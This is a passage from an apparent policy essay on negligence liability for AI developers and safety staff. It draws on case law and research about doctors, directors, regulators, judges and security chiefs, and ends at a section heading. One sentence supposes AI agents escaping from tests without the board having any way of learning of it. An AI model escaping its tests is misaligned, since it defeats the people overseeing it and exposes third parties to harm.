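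Some supporters of negligence liability want it to reach individuals. A Lawfare article argues that focusing on the technology lets AI engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they cause, whereas negligence law directs scrutiny at the people who build and manage the systems. Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* reports that the article considers treating developers as ordinary employees, whose employers would share liability and have strong incentives to insure. If the law instead treated them as professionals, like doctors, they would probably need their own malpractice insurance, and the selection argument would matter more.

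Insurance doesn't remove every burden of being sued. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) point out in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of research on malpractice reform, that doctors who are sued still suffer stress, damage to their reputation and a substantial loss of time. *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) reports that liability law affects company directors even though nearly all of them are insured, perhaps because directors want to avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit. An employee may also have to pay her own lawyer if her employer goes bankrupt or disputes that she was doing her job.

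Most importantly, an employer can't serve a prison sentence or an industry ban for its staff. A candidate might easily value avoiding either at $1 million, in which case the original example applies again. Criminal liability for carelessness, which the Hawley–Murphy bill could impose on developers of hacking agents, might therefore affect recruitment far more than a $50 million verdict against the company.

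### Doctors who can move to another state

Many American doctors pay for their own malpractice insurance, and its price depends partly on state law. If liability drives people out of a profession, states that limit malpractice liability should gain doctors.

Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering have increased the number of doctors in some circumstances but not in others. They see little sign that other reforms affect the number. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported their work with a grant. Helland and Seabury's earlier review, *Tort reform and physician labor supply* (2015), describes a general consensus that reform increases supply, usually among a subset of doctors.

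Several careful studies have found that capping damages did not increase the number of doctors. Texas capped damages in 2003, and its governor, Rick Perry, later claimed that the reform had raised applications to practise there by 57%. *Does tort reform affect physician supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2015) found that the supply of practising doctors in Texas had not been measurably held back before the reform and did not measurably improve after it. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (Paik, Black and Hyman) compared nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 with other states. It found no increase in the total number of doctors treating patients, in rural doctors or in high-risk specialists, with the possible exception of plastic surgeons. The estimates had narrow margins of error, so a large effect is unlikely.

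Baum (2020), in *The effects of medical malpractice tort reform on physician supply*, found few significant effects of caps between 2009 and 2016, and suggests this may be because the caps did not significantly affect what doctors paid for malpractice insurance.

The effects researchers find are concentrated among particular groups of doctors. Matsa (2007), in *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?*, used county records from 1970 to 2000 and found that caps did not change the supply of doctors for the average resident but raised the number of rural specialists by 10% to 12%. Age may matter too. Estimates by Helland and Showalter (2006), in *The Impact of Liability on the Physician Labor Market*, imply that a 10% rise in expected liability reduces the hours worked by doctors aged 55 or over by about 12%, a much larger reduction than for younger doctors. However, Courtemanche and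 Garuccio cite another study in which caps had no effect on the number of older doctors. Both findings could be right if older doctors work fewer hours without leaving.

AI safety staff might respond more strongly than doctors to punishment for mistakes. A surgeon who gives up surgery loses the value of a decade of training, while a machine-learning engineer who gives up safety testing can often take an equally well-paid job building models. But the engineer's employer pays for her insurance, so ordinary civil liability gives her less reason to leave.

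#### Whether reform attracts riskier doctors

Most of this research measures the number of doctors, not their quality. In *Does Malpractice Liability Reform Attract High Risk Doctors?*, Seabury (2009) asked whether lower liability attracts careless doctors. In his model, doctors know how risky they are but hospitals don't. Risky doctors gain most from working where malpractice claims cost less, so they are more willing to move there. Hospitals can then treat a doctor's willingness to work in a high-liability state as a sign that she is careful, and pay her more.

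The number of claims in low-liability states would rise if risky doctors moved there, but also if doctors became less careful after arriving. To distinguish these explanations, Seabury looked at where doctors had worked before. If liability changes how carefully doctors work, a doctor's current state should predict her later claims, but the states she chose earlier should improve that prediction only if liability also sorts doctors by risk.

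Seabury used a national database of malpractice payments covering 129,990 doctors with at least one payment between 1990 and 2008. Doctors in states with more than five of ten common reforms were about 5% more likely to have another payment later. The state where a doctor first chose to work predicted later payments better than the state where she worked now, so Seabury concluded that sorting mattered more than changes in behaviour.

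This is the most direct evidence that negligence liability keeps careless people away, but it has serious limits. The database includes only doctors with at least one payment, and it shows a move only if the doctor had another payment afterwards. Payments are also an imperfect measure of carelessness. The research organisation RAND published the study as a working paper without formal peer review. The 5% difference is also small, much smaller than the gap between the two candidates for the testing job.

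Seabury also points out that if sorting is the main effect, a nationwide reform should change the total risk to patients very little, because risky doctors would have no state with lower liability to move to. The equivalent for AI staff would be moving from jobs that carry personal liability to jobs that do not. If only the head of testing could be punished for an accident, people who expected to make mistakes could avoid the risk by taking a different job at the same lab, where they might do just as much damage.

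### Volunteers who are almost never sued

Between 1984 and 1997, 29 American states and the District of Columbia protected all volunteers from some negligence claims. Most of these laws left volunteers liable for gross negligence or worse. Congress extended similar protection to the remaining states in 1997. In *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished*, Horwitz and Mead (2009) used seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001, with 19,132 respondents, to test whether people volunteered more where they had this protection.

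After allowing for differences such as age, income and religion, Horwitz and Mead estimated that volunteering was about 8 percentage points higher in states that gave volunteers the basic form of immunity. But the difference vanished when they also allowed for the year of the survey. Comparing the same states before and after immunity showed an increase of about 5 points, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Horwitz and Mead argue that many of the laws began at about the same time, so controlling for the year hides part of their effect. That is reasonable, but it also means that the surveys can't separate the effect of the laws from the effects of other changes in those years. The federal law had no detectable effect in the states that previously had no immunity.

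Volunteers seem to be sued rarely, but some people say they avoid volunteering for fear of liability. In four decades of written court decisions, Horwitz and Mead found only 60 cases against volunteers who were not directors, and only seven of these, all since 1978, were straightforward negligence claims. In a 1988 Gallup survey of people who ran non-profit organisations, 16% of directors said they had withheld their services as volunteers for fear of liability, although only 2% had ever been sued. People decide whether to take a job based on the risk they imagine, so a few frightening stories could deter AI safety staff even if courts almost never held one of them personally liable.

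Immunity may also fail to attract people who have never heard of it. All fifty states have Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who give help in an emergency, but Waisman notes in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan* that critics have strongly criticized these laws for failing to encourage anyone to help.

### Company directors who could lose their own money

India offers a better test of personal liability because it made independent directors liable for carelessness and limited companies' ability to protect them. Under the Companies Act of 2013, these directors, who sit on a company's board without managing its daily business, are liable for the company's wrongdoing if they knew of it and consented to it, or if they "had not acted diligently". The act prohibits companies from indemnifying them for corporate wrongdoing, and few had suitable insurance. In some later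 cases, courts froze directors' personal assets.

*Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, 2021) followed companies on India's leading stock exchange from 2009 to 2016. In the year before the personal liability rule took effect, 10.2% of independent directors left their boards. In the rule's first year 13.9% left, mostly by resigning, and the next year 8.6% did. Departures of inside directors, whom the rule did not affect, did not rise significantly. Independent directors were especially likely to leave companies that had broken stock exchange rules and companies that were hard for outsiders to monitor. Among the large companies with data on pay, poorly paid directors accounted for the increase.

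Both halves of the selection argument were partly right. After the reform, directors who had missed at least a quarter of the previous year's meetings became 5.8 percentage points more likely to leave. But so did many of the best-qualified directors, including those with a doctorate, for whom the increase was 6.7 points, and those trained in law, finance or accounting. Boards replaced them with people who had similar qualifications on paper. Share prices fell by about 1.16 percentage points more when a company replaced a director after the reform than before it, which suggests that investors were less impressed, though this estimate is only weakly significant.

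Attendance improved among directors who stayed. Higher meeting fees may partly explain this, and India changed several other rules for boards at about the same time. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen checked many of these changes, including a new requirement to appoint women and limits on how many boards a director could join, and still found a rise in departures, though a brief one. Most directors stayed, which suggests that personal liability for carelessness slightly changes who does a job but does not drive most people out of it.

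In 1999, a US federal appeals court covering California and other western states made shareholder fraud lawsuits harder to bring by requiring claimants to describe evidence of deliberate recklessness. Masulis, Shen and Zou (2025), in *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, compared companies affected by the ruling with others. The quality of newly recruited independent directors improved at the affected companies, mainly on measures of experience, but only among recruits who had not been exposed to such lawsuits before. The effect was stronger at companies that faced a greater risk of lawsuits or had fewer local candidates. The ruling did little to keep good directors already serving.

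This is evidence that a rule limiting liability to something close to deliberate misconduct can attract able people. It doesn't show what happens when a legislature removes negligence claims, because these lawsuits already required more than carelessness before the ruling. It also suggests that newcomers are easier to scare off than people who already do the job. That matters for AI safety, a young field that has to recruit most of its staff from elsewhere.

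### The earthquake scientists of L'Aquila

Doctors and directors mostly fear losing money, but seven Italians who advised the public about earthquakes faced prison. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around L'Aquila, six scientists and engineers on a government commission on major risks met with Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official. Shortly before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives said that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance, instead of spending the night outside as local people traditionally did after a tremor.

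In October 2012, a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter through negligence, sentenced each to six years in prison and barred them from public office. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who chaired the commission by then, resigned the next day and said it could not work calmly under such conditions. Other senior members resigned too.

An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the misleading reassurance and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015. By then the scientists had spent about two years under a conviction and another year waiting for their acquittal to become final. A careful person would consider that risk when deciding whether to advise a government, even if she trusted the appeal courts to acquit her.

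The resignations are evidence that punishing experts for negligence can drive them away, but only a handful of people resigned, all in protest against one judgment. We can't tell from the resignations whether the people who left were more careful than those who stayed. The case also concerns criminal liability for individuals, so it would be a mistake to use it against a rule that makes a company pay for spoiled food.

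### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

Chief information security officers have perhaps the closest existing job to head of safety at an AI lab. They try to prevent rare disasters, often without the power to stop a product launch, and after a successful attack people ask what they knew. Two American cases have made people in this job nervous.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016 when hackers told the company that they had taken data on what turned out to be about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation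 and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

Tim Brown was head of security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to break into the networks of government agencies and businesses in an attack discovered in 2020. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. The SEC wanted to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but allowed a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

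Neither case punished a security chief simply for failing to stop an attack. Sullivan's crimes required knowledge, so a rule limited to deliberate misconduct would have covered him too. The main remaining claim against Brown was that he deceived investors, not that he was careless about passwords. But people considering the job may not distinguish between deliberate misconduct and negligence, and Brown spent two years defending himself against a case that ended without a penalty.

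Surveys suggest that such cases affect how people see the job. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 security chiefs by the security company Proofpoint, about two thirds worried about personal liability, and about seven in ten said they would not join a company unless it offered them directors' and officers' insurance or something similar. In a survey commissioned by the security company BlackFog, 70% of IT decision-makers said that stories of security chiefs facing personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role. Both companies sell products to the people they surveyed, and neither survey tracked what respondents did afterwards. Still, the answers about insurance fit the example of the two candidates, because people seem much more willing to accept the risk when somebody else pays for it.

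### Signing off on safety and building the model

If the law punishes individuals for carelessness, safety staff may face more legal risk than the people who make models more capable. Suppose a model causes a disaster after a head of safety approved its release. Her signature links her to the decision, and the claimant's lawyers can use her job description as a list of things she should have checked. Hundreds of engineers helped make the model capable of causing the disaster, but it would be hard to show that any one of them was careless.

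Company boards offer some evidence that agreeing to check other people's work can bring more legal risk than declining to. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, describes a study of 921 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2010, in which claimants named 11% of the companies' directors as defendants. Members of the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, were much more likely to be named than other independent directors, and made up 54% of the independent directors named. This doesn't mean that claimants chose them unfairly, since the lawsuits were often about misleading accounts.

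Safety staff also have a defence that others lack. If a head of safety advised against a release in writing and her chief executive overruled her, she could show that she had done her job. Someone who is responsible for safety on paper but has too little time, information or authority to ensure it would be at risk of liability. Careful candidates would have good reason to refuse such a job under a negligence rule that reached individuals. A lab could address their concern by giving the head of safety the power to stop a release and requiring the executives who decide on releases to sign off on them too.

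No known survey has asked AI safety staff whether liability would make them turn down or leave a job. Forum discussions have mostly been about how liability affects companies, but one post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, considers individuals. It argues that strict criminal liability would be too harsh because an AI accident might result from an oversight by any of the people involved, or by none of them. If employees could be punished however careful they had been, care would protect them only by making accidents less likely, and they would still risk punishment for accidents nobody could have prevented. That added risk could keep careful people out of these jobs.

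### Careful people and honest people

The research on doctors and directors measures how many people take a job and, less often, how competent they are, but not whether they are honest. Malpractice payments, doctorates and attendance at meetings are weak evidence of whether someone would hide a dangerous test result from her managers.

Personal liability for mistakes might favour dishonest candidates. Suppose the careless candidate for the testing job knows that her true risk is 8%, but is willing to delete logs after an accident and expects this to cut her risk to 2%. She now accepts the job, while the careful and honest candidate, at 4%, still declines. A penalty for deliberate concealment could keep the dishonest candidate out, but only if she thought the lab or a court was likely enough to discover the deletion. If she faced a 2% yearly risk of being caught and losing another $1 million,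 her total expected loss would be $40,000 a year and she would turn the job down.

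## Directors, regulators and judges as models for AI developers

Many areas of law punish bad faith but excuse honest mistakes. If a judge releases a man on bail and he kills someone, the victim's family cannot sue the judge for misjudging him. Savers whose bank collapses often cannot sue the regulator that missed the warning signs, and shareholders seldom recover losses from directors who made a bad investment. An AI developer might reasonably ask for the same treatment.

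The argument for limiting liability to deliberate misconduct is strongest for decisions such as whether to release a new model. Releasing it could lead to a disaster, while holding it back could delay a medical treatment. Only the first mistake is likely to lead to a lawsuit, because a patient would struggle to prove that the delayed model would have saved him. Developers who are liable for only one kind of mistake may become too cautious, and hindsight may lead jurors to condemn a risk that was worth taking. On this view, courts should defer to the people who best understand these decisions unless they acted in bad faith.

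Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that innovative technologies have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits. His examples include Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media. But cars and aircraft also became large industries while their makers faced negligence claims. The rocket example also only partly helps AI developers. A launch company's customers and crew waive their claims against it, but federal law requires the company to insure against claims by people on the ground, who are in the same position as the warehouse company.

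Negligence law already excuses some honest mistakes, because a decision that was reasonable when the developer made it is not negligent, however badly it turns out. The legal scholar Richard Epstein similarly argued that if liability already depends on reasonable care, immunity for public officials who acted reasonably and in good faith adds little to the ordinary rule. The analogy to directors, regulators and judges therefore helps developers only if it justifies excusing unreasonable mistakes as well. All three groups have some protection of that kind, but the protections differ in whom they cover and whose claims they bar.

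### Directors and their shareholders

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors' honest business decisions. Most jurisdictions have the rule or an equivalent, according to *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025). In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who challenges a decision must rebut that presumption. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* mentions a New York case in which the board of American Express escaped liability even though it gave up a large tax saving without a convincing reason.

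The Delaware judge William Allen, in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International* (1996), explained that this protection is in shareholders' interest. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning a company $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. On average it gains $40 million, so shareholders should want it. A director who owns 0.1% of the company would gain only $40,000 on average. If courts made her repay the loss after one failure in 20, she would pay an average of $1 million, so she would vote against the project.

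Directors can lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they don't inform themselves, as they did in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, arranged to sell the company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. He had based the price on what a buyer could finance, without finding out what the company was worth. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after hearing him speak for 20 minutes, and no director read the contract before Van Gorkom signed it that evening. Nobody alleged fraud or self-dealing, but Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. If the same rule covered an AI company's release decisions, the company would still have to show that it had looked at the evidence first.

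The ruling alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the state's *General Corporation Law*, which lets a company's charter release directors from paying damages even for gross negligence. A charter cannot protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. Since 2022 it can also protect senior officers, though not from claims brought on the company's behalf. These clauses are now standard, and they come close to making directors pay damages only for deliberate misconduct.

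Directors must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. This duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for patient referrals. Shareholders wanted the directors to reimburse the company. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached their duty, and approved a settlement that improved the company's controls. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system.

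Shareholders sometimes overcome that standard. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after three people died from listeria in its products. Inspectors had repeatedly found hygiene problems in its factories and tests had detected listeria, but according to the complaint the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. An AI lab's directors might face a similar claim if they had no way of learning that agents were escaping from tests.

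However, the Blue Bell case was about the money shareholders had lost after the outbreak, not what the company owed the families of the dead. Section 102(b)(7) likewise covers only directors' liability "to the corporation or its stockholders". If the shareholders of the lab in the warehouse case successfully sued its directors on the company's behalf, the directors would pay the lab, not the owner of the spoiled food.

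Directors' duties to investors are narrow too. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm Meta might do to other companies its shareholders had invested in. The judge, Travis Laster, held that directors owe their duties to their own company's shareholders as investors in that company. The business judgment rule governs the relationship between directors and those shareholders, so it doesn't reduce what a company owes to outsiders.

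A company can therefore pay for conduct even when its directors owe nothing for it. In 2019 the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay $209.2 million to settle government claims over how it dispensed insulin pens. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* reports that a court later dismissed shareholders' claims against the directors. An AI company could not use the business judgment rule to avoid paying the warehouse company, because the rule does not give any company that protection.

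### Regulators and the public

Regulators are a better precedent for developers, because regulators' immunity can leave injured strangers with no claim against either the official or the agency. A common justification, given by the Australian Law Reform Commission (2016), is that governments perform unique functions for the public good, and some kinds of liability could make these very difficult or too expensive to perform.

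The US government has accepted liability for many careless acts by its employees since 1946, but not for acts that involve policy discretion, even if an official abuses that discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court said this exception applies only if the official had a choice and the choice was of a kind that involves public policy.

In 1973 a fire on a Boeing 707 operated by the airline Varig killed 124 people near Paris. The airline and victims' families argued that American regulators had certified the aircraft carelessly. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government was immune because it had made a policy decision to rely on spot checks of manufacturers' work. The ruling gave Boeing no immunity. In *Berkovitz*, by contrast, the Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine pursue their claim, because they alleged that regulators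 had licensed the vaccine without receiving the test data the rules required, and regulators had no discretion to ignore those rules.

This exception usually leaves the government liable for everyday carelessness. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who causes a collision while driving on government business. The driver makes constant choices, but they aren't about policy. Leaving a server off a list is more like careless driving than like deciding how to inspect aircraft. If a federal laboratory had run the warehouse test, the government might have had to pay for the food. The exception better suits a decision to release a powerful AI model, which requires someone to weigh public benefits against public risks.

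When a government acts like a private company, courts have also often treated it like one. A torts text on Open Casebook gives the example of a customer who slips on a wet floor in a post office. There is little reason to give the Postal Service a defence that a shopkeeper would not have. A developer that sells access to its models is already a private business, like the shop.

A private company can sometimes share the government's immunity. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who had drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

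- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

An AI company that built a military system to detailed government specifications might qualify, but a lab that designs its own products and tests would not, because no public official made those choices.

Britain gives its financial regulator broader protection. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and its staff are immune from damages claims over their regulatory work, unless they acted in bad faith or violated human rights law. English law also lets people sue over deliberate abuses of official power, under a tort called misfeasance in public office.

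The leading case on that tort is *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000). Thousands of depositors sued the Bank of England, which had a similar immunity, over its supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud. The House of Lords held that the claimants had to prove that officials had either meant to injure them or knowingly acted unlawfully, aware that this would probably cause harm. Recklessness was enough, but only if the officials had recognised that they might be acting unlawfully and causing harm, and had not cared.

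The depositors therefore had to prove something very close to deliberate misconduct. Proving carelessness would not have been enough, so they accused the Bank's officials of dishonesty. The trial began in January 2004 and lasted 256 days before the failed bank's liquidators abandoned the case, 12 years after the depositors first sued. Negligence might have been easier to prove, but the Bank could then also have had to pay for honest errors in supervision. The case shows that a deliberate-misconduct rule does not always spare honest people a long lawsuit, and can expose them to a more serious accusation than carelessness.

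### Judges and appeals

American judges have even wider protection. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who believed that surgeons were removing her appendix. She learned the truth only after she married and could not become pregnant. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge. Judges are immune from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they act in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". An AI developer with the same immunity would have far more protection than SB 3444 would give it, because it would not have to pay damages even for harm it intended.

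Judges have unusual protection from lawsuits for good reasons. Most cases disappoint somebody, who may then blame the judge. If losing parties could sue, a second judge would have to re-examine the dispute to decide whether the first had been careless, and the loser of that case might sue the second judge. Appeals correct mistakes better because they can reverse a bad decision. But an appeal was useless to the girl in Stump's case, because she did not know about the order until long after surgeons had carried it out.

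EU law makes an exception for the highest courts, whose decisions nobody can appeal. Gerhard Köbler, a professor in Austria, was denied a long-service payment because he had spent part of his career at universities in other EU countries. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that a member state may have to compensate people when one of its top courts manifestly breaches EU law. To decide whether an error is manifest, courts consider factors such as how clear the rule was and whether the mistake was excusable. Köbler lost because the Austrian court's error did not meet that standard.

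Three years later, in *Traghetti del Mediterraneo*, the European Court considered an Italian law that limited the state's liability to intentional fault and serious misconduct by judges. It held that Italy could not use this limit to avoid paying for other manifest errors by a top court. So even for judges, the Court did not let a rule close to the deliberate-misconduct rule exclude all other claims. It did not require the judges to pay the damages themselves.

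### Whether immunity works well in these jobs

Shareholders at many companies have accepted charters that excuse directors' carelessness, which offers some support for protecting directors. Research on recruitment also suggests that protection can attract some able directors. But Open Casebook points out that directors and managers have a conflict of interest even without fraud, because they do the work while shareholders receive most of the benefits. Directors who face no risk of damages for negligence may not work hard enough to inform themselves.

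Regulators' immunity can leave victims dependent on politicians. The British investment company London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, owing about 11,600 people £237 million. An inquiry by Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, found that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. Because of the FCA's immunity, the investors could not recover damages by proving this in court, but the government created a scheme that paid many of them 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000. Both the inquiry and the compensation required the government to act. A single company whose food an AI agent had spoiled would probably get much less political attention.

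Immunity may also be unnecessary when an employer pays. American police officers have qualified immunity, which bars civil-rights claims for damages unless the officer violated clearly established law. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, reported in 2014 that officers in 44 large jurisdictions had personally paid only 0.02% of the money claimants recovered over six years. Their employers or insurers paid almost all the rest. This greatly weakens the claim that officers need immunity to avoid financial ruin, though courts often say that it also protects them from the burden of lawsuits.

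Legislators may grant immunity because they expect lawsuits that never come. *Removing Torts* (Grey, 2025) describes how American business groups warned during the pandemic of unfounded claims by infected customers and employees, but very few people filed such claims. Grey proposes a presumption against immunity for private industry, which a legislature could overcome only after examining the public interest at stake, the actual threat from lawsuits, the effect on victims and deterrence, and whether narrower protection would be enough. An AI developer that seeks immunity should therefore have to show which useful projects negligence claims would prevent, and why courts would be likely to uphold those claims.

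CALI's *Immunities*, a casebook chapter, notes that courts and legislatures have reduced or abolished the immunities that charities and spouses once had. Charities are a useful comparison because some AI companies also claim a public mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. If a charitable hospital usually has to pay damages for its carelessness, a public mission is not a good enough reason to excuse an AI company.

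### What justifies immunity

Four conditions help explain why the law protects directors, regulators and judges. The table compares their positions with that of a frontier developer sued by a stranger, such as the warehouse company.

| Condition | Directors sued by shareholders | Regulators | Judges | Frontier developers sued by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else can correct mistakes | Shareholders can replace them | Courts and legislators can intervene | Higher courts can reverse most decisions | Regulators have limited powers |
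| The decision-maker does not profit from the risk | Outside directors usually gain little | Yes | Yes | No |
| The decision-maker must decide | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually not |
| Victims agreed to the risk or can spread the loss | Both | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes, for smaller losses |

#### Correcting mistakes

Developers face some public oversight under laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but no authority routinely checks a lab's test environments before an agent runs. Ramakrishnan called pre-release regulation "anemic" and expected negligence law to provide much of the oversight until regulation improved. If a regulator inspected every environment and could stop a test, developers would have a better case for immunity, because the regulator might find the unlisted server.

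Even then, correcting the mistake afterwards might not help the victim. An appeal court can restore a litigant's rights, but patching software after a warehouse's food has spoiled only prevents further losses. Without compensation or another remedy, the warehouse bears the whole loss of the spoiled food.

#### Profit and the cost of caution

Allen's argument for protecting directors depends on them bearing a large loss while receiving little of the gain. A developer that harms strangers is in the opposite position. Without liability for negligence, the developer whose agent earns $60 million a year would keep that money while exposing other people to $200 million of expected harm.

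A subtler argument for protecting people who do not profit comes from *Who Should Be Immune from Tort Liability?* (De Geest, 2012), which found that people with immunity typically do not bear the full cost of the precautions they take. Suppose a regulator can approve a drug now or require six more months of tests. The tests would prevent $10 million of expected harm, but would cost the manufacturer $30 million and patients $20 million in lost benefits. The regulator should approve the drug now. But if she were personally liable and thought a jury might wrongly find her negligent, she would order the tests, because she would bear none of their cost.

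De Geest concludes that the law should treat such people more leniently and make the standard more predictable, perhaps by requiring gross negligence. His argument is weaker for a developer deciding whether to test its own product. Suppose testing would reduce the developer's expected damages by $10 million but cause a delay that costs it $30 million. The developer would not run the tests even if a jury was certain to blame it. Its own costs already discourage excessive caution, so immunity isn't needed to do so.

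The developer may be more like the regulator if most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose delay would cost the developer only $5 million and the public the other $45 million. The developer would run the tests if it thought the chance of a mistaken verdict was above 50%. This supports clear standards for decisions with large public benefits, but it does little to excuse a lab that left a server off a list, because checking the list again would have cost the public almost nothing.

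#### A duty to decide

A judge generally cannot refuse a case because it is difficult. A regulator cannot avoid harm by doing nothing, because delaying every drug also harms people. An AI lab, by contrast, can normally postpone a test or a release without breaking the law.

Developers may reply that a less careful rival will go ahead if they wait. That can be a good reason to move quickly, and a court could consider it when deciding what was reasonable, but it does not create a duty to act. A delivery company is liable for careless driving as well as reckless driving, even if slowing down would lose it customers. Developers would have a stronger argument for immunity if a government ordered them to build something in an emergency. Congress has protected makers of emergency medicines in a related way, and *Boyle* already protects some companies that follow military specifications.

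#### Consent and insurance

Trans Union's shareholders chose to invest in the company and could spread their money across many others. Investors can also read a company's charter before they buy shares. A developer can ask its customers to accept some of the risk, since a contract can sometimes limit the duty of care, as Lawfare notes. But the warehouse company had no contract with the lab and no chance to refuse the risk.

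The warehouse company could insure its food, so an ordinary accident need not ruin the company. Insurance would help much less if the same agent spoiled food in thousands of warehouses at once, because many customers of the same insurers would file claims at the same time. Illinois's SB 3444 would bar negligence claims only after disasters of about that size, when victims are least able to spread the loss among themselves.

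A legislature can bar lawsuits and still compensate victims. Workers' compensation laws generally prevent injured employees from suing their employers for negligence, but entitle them to benefits without proof of fault. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability and created a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. Grey observes that most of the immunities she examined had no alternative compensation scheme. A fund for AI disasters would remove one objection to immunity, but it would encourage precautions only if developers paid into it according to their risk.

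### Treating safety staff like public officials

Safety staff resemble regulators more than their employers do. A head of safety may have to approve or reject a release, and others can review her decision. If she delays the release, her employer bears most of the cost. By De Geest's reasoning, the threat of personal liability could make her block useful models to protect herself.

However, safety staff often have a financial interest that regulators do not. An employee with $5 million of her company's shares may gain a lot from a successful release, and the executive who wants to launch the model may decide her bonus. These pressures could make her too willing to approve the release. A company that wanted its safety staff to be treated like public officials should at least not tie their pay to whether or how quickly a model is released.

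A legislature could protect a company's staff without protecting the company. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, a person injured by a federal employee's ordinary negligence at work generally has to sue the United States, not the employee. A similar rule for AI would let the warehouse company sue the lab but not the engineer who left out the server. California employers already cover most of their employees' losses from such suits, but the rule would also spare the engineer the stress of being a defendant. Aviation similarly shields people who report mistakes while still requiring the airline to compensate passengers.

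This distinction does not hold in every case, because US agencies are also immune when they make protected policy decisions. If a federal agency decided to release an AI model after weighing its benefits and risks, the people it injured might have no claim against either the official or the government. But a private developer, unlike the agency, would have chosen to take on the task and would keep much of the profit.

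Independent evaluators, who test a developer's models without selling them, have a stronger case for protection from negligence liability than the developer. The closest precedent is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent company. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on the balance sheet, though they could be liable for fraud. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the judgment, worried that a single oversight could expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of.

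A small non-profit evaluator could face the same danger if it missed a flaw in a model that millions of people used. *Ultramares* is a limited precedent, though, because it concerned financial loss and courts take physical injury more seriously. Evaluators that charge high fees and compete for developers' business would also have a weaker case for protection than non-profits. But a legislature could protect evaluators from negligence claims while leaving developers liable for their own carelessness, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer.

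## Rules that treat carelessness and deliberate misconduct differently

Protecting evaluators from negligence claims while leaving developers liable for negligence would apply two fault standards to the same accident. Lawmakers have made similar compromises in other industries. Britain imprisons bankers only for conscious wrongdoing but makes banks pay for carelessness too. American oil law reserves the largest penalties for the worst conduct, and American nuclear law requires operators to carry insurance. California considered protecting AI developers from lawsuits in return for a safety certificate. Each design should make companies careful, get victims paid, and leave honest people willing to do the work.

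### Prison for reckless bankers

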